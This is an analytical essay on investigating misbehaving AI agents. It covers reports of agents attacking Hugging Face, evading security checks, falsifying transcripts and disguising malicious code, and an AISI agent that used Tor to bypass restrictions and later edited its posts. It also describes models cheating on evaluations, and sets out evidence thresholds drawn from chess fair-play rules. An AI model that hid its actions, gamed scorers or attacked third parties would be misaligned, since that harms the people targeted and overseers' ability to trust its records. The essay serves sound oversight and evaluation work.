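The agents that wrote these remarks and carried on were acting deliberately in the sense used in this reference. It is less certain how many of the 700 did this, because the investigators looked for such remarks in only a small sample. Some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents. That could help explain why they joined the attack, but another agent's request did not make it part of the task.

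Agents also tried to hide what they were doing. One described a malicious code change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics", and others worked out how to avoid automatic security checks. Nearly all of this was aimed at software, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. The concealment is therefore much better evidence that agents expected the scorer to reject their work than that they were plotting against OpenAI's staff. None of the agents warned a human, and only three to six considered it.

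The faulty tasks still gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 22% of tasks that no model has ever solved.

### The falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of the agent's actions. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and none concealed a larger act. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

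A perfect falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues doubt that any agent achieved this, because they would expect to see attempts of intermediate quality first, and they saw none. Their argument is sensible, but it relies on the transcripts whose accuracy is in question.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

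In this case, the agents' reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of their actions. The agents believed that the scorer would check their actions, but they seemed not to worry that it might also read their reasoning. A search for agents planning to falsify their reasoning found none. That could easily change if models learn that scorers read their reasoning too.

### Records that the agent cannot write

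Developers can make it hard to change a log afterwards. One method is to link the entries with hashes, the short fingerprints that detect edits to a scoring script. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, each new hash also covers the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

If each log entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, altering entry 50 changes its hash and every later one. If a separate machine that the agent can't reach stores the latest hash every minute, anyone can later check whether the earlier entries are still the same.

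Hashing would not have caught the false entries in the OpenAI transcripts, because they were already false when the system recorded them. To catch such entries, an investigator needs a second record of the same action from a system the agent doesn't control. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the network log shows a large upload at the same moment, at least one of the records is wrong.

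An investigator can compare a random sample of entries with reliable outside logs instead of checking every entry. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 will usually expose the falsification if at least 1% of the entries are false. This works only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere. A calculation that stays on the agent's own machine won't appear in any network log, so the system that records commands also has to run outside that machine.

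The logs also need accurate times. The OpenAI transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make the agent that first invented a technique appear to have copied it from another.

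Finally, an investigator needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who has held the evidence since its creation and who could have changed it. The message board's chain of custody was weak because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from July 19 to confirm this.

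### What Hugging Face's logs added

Hugging Face discovered the attack without seeing any of OpenAI's records. Its security software used a language model to sort alerts, several of which together pointed to an intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack code, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Using GLM-5.2 also made its analysis independent of the OpenAI model that the outside investigators later relied on.

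The fuller timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs it recovered from a third party's hacked machine, which the agents had used as a base. The agents had full control of that machine and could have changed its logs. Hugging Face also matched the actions with logs from its own platform, which makes the reconstruction more credible.

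Comparing the two companies' records also identified the attacker. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The matching credentials alone didn't prove that the two companies were investigating the same attack, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account. The three matches together are hard to explain unless it was the same attack.

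Even good server logs show only part of what happened. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been one attacker. Only OpenAI's transcripts showed that there were about 700.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Outside records also exposed the incident at AISI, in which agents targeted real people. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Staff then read the agent's transcript and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but agents had been targeting people since July 25.

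In both incidents, general security monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI's decisive alert, on July 19, was about unusual account activity. AISI had no system monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, but they all came from ten runs, so agents misbehaved in 8% of runs rather than 16%. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

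When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Unlike OpenAI's agents, it changed a record on another company's website, where a human reviewer had already seen and rejected the code. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test machine or attack the institute's systems, so there is less reason to doubt these transcripts than OpenAI's.

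### Who should investigate, and on what terms

After the attack on Hugging Face became public, AI executives called on OpenAI to release more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. Without the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own failure. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, and they reached different conclusions from the company's about motive and falsified transcripts.

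The terms still gave OpenAI a lot of control. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI restricted the dates that the investigators could examine, and that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact prompt and the agents' real messages. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to print only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

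The investigators also had a reason to be lenient. They write in a footnote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement when drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

METR and Redwood, like the NBA when it looked into Terry Rozier, had no power to demand evidence. Prosecutors could compel a company to hand over records, and Schneier asked why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer crime law. But prosecutors might take years and publish little, while the METR and Redwood report came out within six weeks of Hugging Face's first disclosure.

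A voluntary investigation could have better terms without losing that speed. The company could give a neutral third party a copy of all relevant records, with their hashes, as soon as it discovers an incident. The investigators could choose the dates and search terms themselves, and someone outside the company could settle disputes over redactions. AISI plans to have METR review AISI's own incident and was still working out the review's scope when it published its account.

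## How many false accusations can be tolerated

Even a good investigation leaves some doubt. How much doubt is acceptable before anyone acts on the findings depends on how much harm a false accusation would do compared with a missed case of tampering. A false accusation wastes an hour if it only leads someone to read a transcript, but it could disrupt everyone who uses a model if it leads to that model being withdrawn.

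### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a false accusation costs F and a miss, meaning tampering that nobody acts on, costs M. If p is the probability of tampering, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the odds of tampering after seeing the evidence. By Bayes's rule, these equal the likelihood ratio L times the odds beforehand, b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. So the rule becomes

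L > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b.

In words, act when the likelihood ratio exceeds the relative cost of a false accusation times the odds of innocence before the evidence.

With a base rate of 1%, the odds against tampering are 99 to 1. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, an accusation is justified only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10 × 99 = 990, which puts the probability of tampering above 91%. The monitor from the first example, with a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, gives a likelihood ratio of 17 and a probability of 15%.

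The same flag is a good reason to read the transcript. A ratio of 17 is enough to justify reading it whenever missing a case of tampering is more than about six times (99 / 17) as bad as a false alarm. Most laboratories would accept that trade-off if a false alarm takes only an hour of somebody's time.

The answer also depends on the base rate of tampering, which few laboratories know to within a factor of ten. If the base rate is 0.1% rather than 1%, the likelihood ratio needed for the decision with more serious consequences rises from 990 to 9,990. If it is 10%, the ratio falls to 90. A decision justified at only one end of the plausible range of base rates needs more evidence.

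False accusations and missed tampering often harm different people. A developer loses money if it wrongly withdraws a model, while its customers may suffer most from tampering it misses. A developer that counts only its own losses will demand too much evidence before it acts.

### What a second review adds

A second reviewer who checks every flagged run can provide stronger evidence. Suppose this reviewer is as accurate as the first monitor and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. It would then confirm the flags on about 72 of the 85 tampered runs and 25 of the 495 clean ones, raising the share of flags that are correct from 15% to just under 75%.

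The likelihood ratios multiply to 17 × 17 = 289, which is still below 990. A third independent reviewer would raise the product to 4,913. But each reviewer wrongly clears 15% of tampered runs, so requiring all three to flag a run would catch only 61 of the original 100.

Now suppose the second reviewer makes mostly the same mistakes as the first. Of the runs that the monitor flagged, it confirms 95% of the tampered ones and 80% of the clean ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 15% to 17%.

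To judge how much a reviewer will add, the laboratory needs to know how often the reviewer clears clean runs that the first monitor flagged, not just its overall accuracy. The laboratory can measure this by giving the reviewer a mixture of false alarms and real tampering from earlier checks, without saying which is which. A different kind of evidence, such as a hash of the scoring script, will probably add more than another language model reading the same transcript.

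If nobody knows how closely the monitors' errors are related, the laboratory can average their e-values instead of multiplying them. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, recommend this for combining evidence about suspected chess cheats. Two flags with e-values of 17 have an average of 17 and a product of 289. The product keeps false alarms within the stated limit only if the monitors are independent, but the average does so however closely their errors are related. Averaging is very cautious, and a second flag with the same e-value adds nothing to the first.

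### When one agent's cheating leads to another's

Cases of tampering can also depend on one another. Vaid studied this in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round and worked on a problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. One planted agent in each network cheated every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

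The probability that a flagged agent cheated depends on where it was working. With a likelihood ratio of 17, a flag raises the probability of cheating from 44% to 93% for an agent with a cheating neighbour, and from 2% to 26% for one without.

The higher figure applies only if the neighbour really cheated. If the neighbour has only been flagged, and has a 26% chance of having cheated, the second agent's probability of having cheated is about 13% before its own flag and about 71% after. An investigator who treated the first flag as proof would put the latter figure at 93%, and one false accusation could then make a whole group of honest agents look guilty.

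Counting cheaters can be just as misleading. If 50 agents in one network cheat, all of them may have copied the same planted cheater, so they are much weaker evidence about the model than 50 agents that cheat in separate runs. Whether agents cheated also depended heavily on the problem they were given. When Vaid gave agents in some networks a second problem, none cheated, although they too had a planted cheater to copy.

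A missed cheat does more harm when other agents copy it, which they may do once the scorer has accepted it. In a separate experiment by Vaid, 96% of agents cheated when the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut this to 68%, so a late correction only partly prevented copying. Prompt rejection did not fully prevent it either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated.

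### Excluding a score

Discarding a suspicious score can distort a result as much as keeping it. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

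The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating runs are counted as failures, which is METR's standard method, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes. The 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours and is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

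Very few tasks determine the upper end of the estimate. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model tries each of the five once and passes three. If an evaluator mistakes one honest pass for cheating, the pass rate falls from 60% to 40%, below the 50% threshold that defines the time horizon.

Whether missed cheating is worse than a false accusation depends on what the score is for. A customer choosing a model loses money if cheating inflates its score, so counting every suspicious run as a failure is the cautious choice. The same rule is risky for a government checking whether the model is dangerous. The government has more to fear from a score that is too low, because an honest success counted as a failure could hide a dangerous ability.

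METR was right to publish all three estimates, because readers could see how much the result depended on how METR treated cheating. But its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model it was testing, and partly on the long-term trend.

When a task is easy to repeat, an evaluator can replace a doubtful run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, cleared 59 of its 60 main runs. In the other, the agent knowingly downloaded a detector trained partly on the test dataset. The researchers blocked the source, repeated the run and used the new result. The evidence was unusually good because the agent had described the download in its final write-up. But even if the accusation had been wrong, it would have led to little more than one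 extra run.

Repeating runs can bias the average score downward. If an evaluator repeats only the runs with surprisingly high scores, ordinary results will replace some honest lucky ones, while the unlucky results stay. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing which runs to repeat based on what the agent did, regardless of score.

Checking also takes time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and warns that this delays reliable results. If a developer releases the model before the review is finished, the results come too late to inform the release decision.

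### The thresholds in chess

Chess officials have had to put numbers on these trade-offs. A player can cheat by getting moves from an engine, a program far stronger than any human. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, compares how often a player chose the engine's favourite moves with how often an honest player of the same rating would have chosen them. If rᵢ is the chance that an honest player finds the engine's move in position i, and m is the number of matches, then

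z = (m − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded expectations. FIDE combines it with two related scores. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations*, in force since November 18, 2024, set three thresholds. The last column of the table shows roughly what each threshold would require from a player who faced 200 positions and had a 50% chance of matching the engine in each.

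| Evidence | z-score | Chance for an honest player | Matches out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics supporting other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 118 |
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 131 |
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 136 |

If a player's score is above either of the two higher thresholds, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player must rebut this if the case goes ahead. FIDE estimates that an online score of 4.25 makes the odds of cheating about 1,000 to 1. It places this near the top of the 99% to 99.9% range it treats as "comfortable satisfaction", the standard sports arbitrators use without fixing a percentage.

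The online threshold is lower because online cheating is much more common. Kenneth Regan, the computer scientist who designed FIDE's approved method, estimates that about 1 player in 50 cheats online, and between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 in person. If the test catches half of all cheats, the odds that an online player who scores above 4.25 cheated are about 950 to 1, which is close to FIDE's figure. For an in-person player who scores above 5.00, the same assumption gives odds of only about 170 to 350 to 1, so the higher threshold makes up for only part of the difference in base rates.

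The number of players also matters. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player performances a year (Regan 2025, *Arbiters Corner April 2025*). At that volume, a threshold of 4.25 would wrongly flag about one honest performance a year, and a threshold of 5.00 about one every 35 years.

A score of 2.50 is far too weak to use alone. For in-person play, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that a player with that score cheated would be below 2%, even if every cheat scored that high. Raising it to 99% would require other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6,000. Catching a player reading engine moves from a phone might be strong enough evidence, but finding that a player forgot to hand in a phone probably would not be.

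Regan also separates a quick screening test from a slower full test, which officials can use for a judgement. The screening test compares a player with broad averages for their rating. The full test examines the particular positions the player faced, which takes hours per game. It often shows that the good moves were unusually easy to find, which removes the suspicion. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s got a screening score equivalent to a z-score of 5 despite scoring only four points from nine games.

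Critics mainly complain that the system misses too many cheats. The grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said on a podcast that he knew of a cheat it had missed, and another grandmaster, Evgeny Gleizerov, argued that it catches crude cheats while shielding clever ones, Time reported in 2022. Regan accepted that a player who cheats only once or twice a game could gain an advantage without being detected.

That advantage can be large. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, ran a million games for each of several cheating strategies, using an engine weakened to the level of an ordinary club player. With no help, the player with the white pieces scored an average of 0.51 points per game. One well-chosen move from a stronger engine raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Five moves chosen at random raised it only to about 0.59. The figures may differ for people, since these games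 were between programs, but they show that a high threshold on the total number of moves that match an engine's can miss the most effective cheating.

Turk and Polson point out that the z-score also ignores where matching moves occur, so a cheat could get help in the hardest positions and hide it by deliberately playing worse elsewhere. Their alternative tests whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, it caught 98% of blatant cheats but almost none of the subtlest ones, and it has no record yet against real cheats.

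These criticisms don't show that FIDE should lower its thresholds. With a lower threshold on the same statistic, FIDE would accuse many more honest players and still miss someone who cheats once a game. Officials learn more by adding other evidence, such as whether an online player kept switching to another window. According to Time, FIDE had never punished a player on statistics alone as of 2022.

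FIDE also punishes reckless accusers. In July 2026 its ethics commission banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, largely over his public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. FIDE said he had exposed them to unjustified reputational and psychological harm. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) quotes Naroditsky as saying that whenever he did well, "people assume the worst of intentions". The commission did not decide whether Kramnik's statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. He said he would appeal.

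In an earlier dispute, Kramnik questioned a run of online games in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46. Such a streak is rare, but *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) put the probability that Nakamura had not cheated at 99.6%. That figure depends on a starting assumption about how likely he was to cheat, taken from an assessment by another former champion, Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik argued from the rarity of the streak and did not state such an assumption.

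### Proving that false alarms are rare

A laboratory can apply the cost rule only if it knows its monitor's false-positive rate, and proving that the rate is low takes a lot of data. If the rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 1,014 reviewed clean runs in METR's MALT dataset could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With a detection rate of 85%, its likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 288, almost the same as the combined ratio of two independent reviewers with ratios of 17 each.

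Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm. A rate of 0.1% would still not quite justify a response that needs a ratio of 990, because 0.85 / 0.001 is 850. That response would need a rate below 0.086%, which takes about 3,500 such runs to show.

A single false alarm raises the number of clean runs needed to show a false-alarm rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Good monitors will therefore often fail a 3,000-run test. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing it without a false alarm.

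Turk and Polson faced the same limit. Their test raised no false alarms in 400 simulated honest matches, which shows that the false-alarm rate is below 0.75%, low enough for their target of 1%. Directly confirming FIDE's in-person figure of 1 in 3.5 million would take more than 10 million honest records, so chess officials have to trust that the bell curve stays accurate far beyond the results they can check.

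A laboratory could also use MALT's 8,229 presumed clean runs to estimate a monitor's false-positive rate, even though roughly 6% are mislabelled. People would need to read only the flagged runs, because only a flagged run can be a false alarm. A monitor that caught most of the tampering hidden in this set would flag over 400 runs. If the readers confirmed that every flag was right, the roughly 7,700 remaining clean runs would put the false-positive rate below 0.04%. The readers would have to be very careful, since one mistaken confirmation would hide a false alarm.

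All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the 1,014 clean runs consist of about ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the correlation between the monitor's errors on attempts at the same task is 0.3. The effective number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation. Here it is about 274, which raises the upper limit on the false-positive rate from 0.3% to about 1.1%. Adding new tasks would lower this limit much more than repeating the old ones.

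A false-positive rate also applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30% of harmless outputs from agents' tools in one benchmark and 67% in another. If its detection rate were 85% in all three cases, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be 170 for web pages, less than 3 in the first benchmark and about 1.3 in the second.

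Testing a detector on the wrong clean cases can completely hide its false accusations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for agents that leak data because an attacker has planted something in their memory. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on sessions in which the attacker had planted the memory but no data had leaked. They then collected 4,360 ordinary sessions and found that the detector flagged agents for looking something up in memory and then sending an email, as an uncompromised assistant does when it checks a deadline before writing to its team.

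A laboratory cannot assume that its detector's flags will be correct as often as those in another study, because that share depends on how common cheating is. Vaid's detector was right in 78% of its flags at first and in at least 99.4% after a revision, as judged by language models that were not told the experimental condition. But cheating was common in many of those experiments. If half the submissions had been cheats, 99.4% would mean that the detector was about 166 times as likely to flag a cheat as an honest submission (a likelihood ratio of 166). If only 1% of submissions were cheats, about 63% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

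### A threshold for each response

Evidence strong enough to justify one response can be far too weak for another. The cost ratios in this table are the author's judgement, not taken from a published standard. The likelihood ratios assume a base rate of 1%. The last column gives the number of clean runs, all without a false alarm, needed to show that a single monitor with an 85% detection rate meets the threshold.

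| Response | Cost of a false accusation relative to a miss | Probability of tampering needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the run to a person for review | 0.1 | 9% | 9.9 | 35 |
| Exclude the score | 1 | 50% | 99 | 350 |
| Withdraw the model | 10 | 91% | 990 | 3,500 |
| Make a public accusation | 100 | 99% | 9,900 | 35,000 |

The monitor's ratio of 17 is enough to justify a review, much as a financial firm has to report a trade on "reasonable suspicion" without proving abuse. Two independent reviewers, with a combined ratio of 289, could justify excluding the score. Three could justify withdrawing the model if they were independent, but language models that read the same transcript rarely are. METR considers monitors useful when people can check some false alarms, and sees significant room for improvement where very few false alarms are acceptable.

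The relative harm of misses and false alarms is most debatable when deciding whether to withdraw a model. If an agent can reach a hospital's computers or a company's payment system, missing real tampering could do far more harm than an unnecessary interruption. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is the same as for a review, and the monitor's flag is enough. A pause needs less evidence than a withdrawal because it does less harm, so the developer can pause the agent at once and wait for stronger evidence before withdrawing the model permanently.

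The accuser also has to be clear about what the evidence supports. Suppose a command log makes it 99% certain that an agent rewrote its scorer, and there is a 60% chance that an agent that did this knew the task forbade it. The accuser can then say publicly that the agent rewrote the scorer, but not that it did so deliberately, because the probability of that is only about 59%, far below the threshold for a public accusation.

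An evaluator needs much less evidence to share a suspicion privately than to publish it. FIDE's rules let a player report a suspicion to an arbiter during a competition, but forbid accusations without reasonable grounds. An evaluator could send the developer the transcript before publishing. The developer may know of an innocent explanation, such as a leaked answer or a recent change to the model. If it doesn't, the evaluator has lost little by asking.
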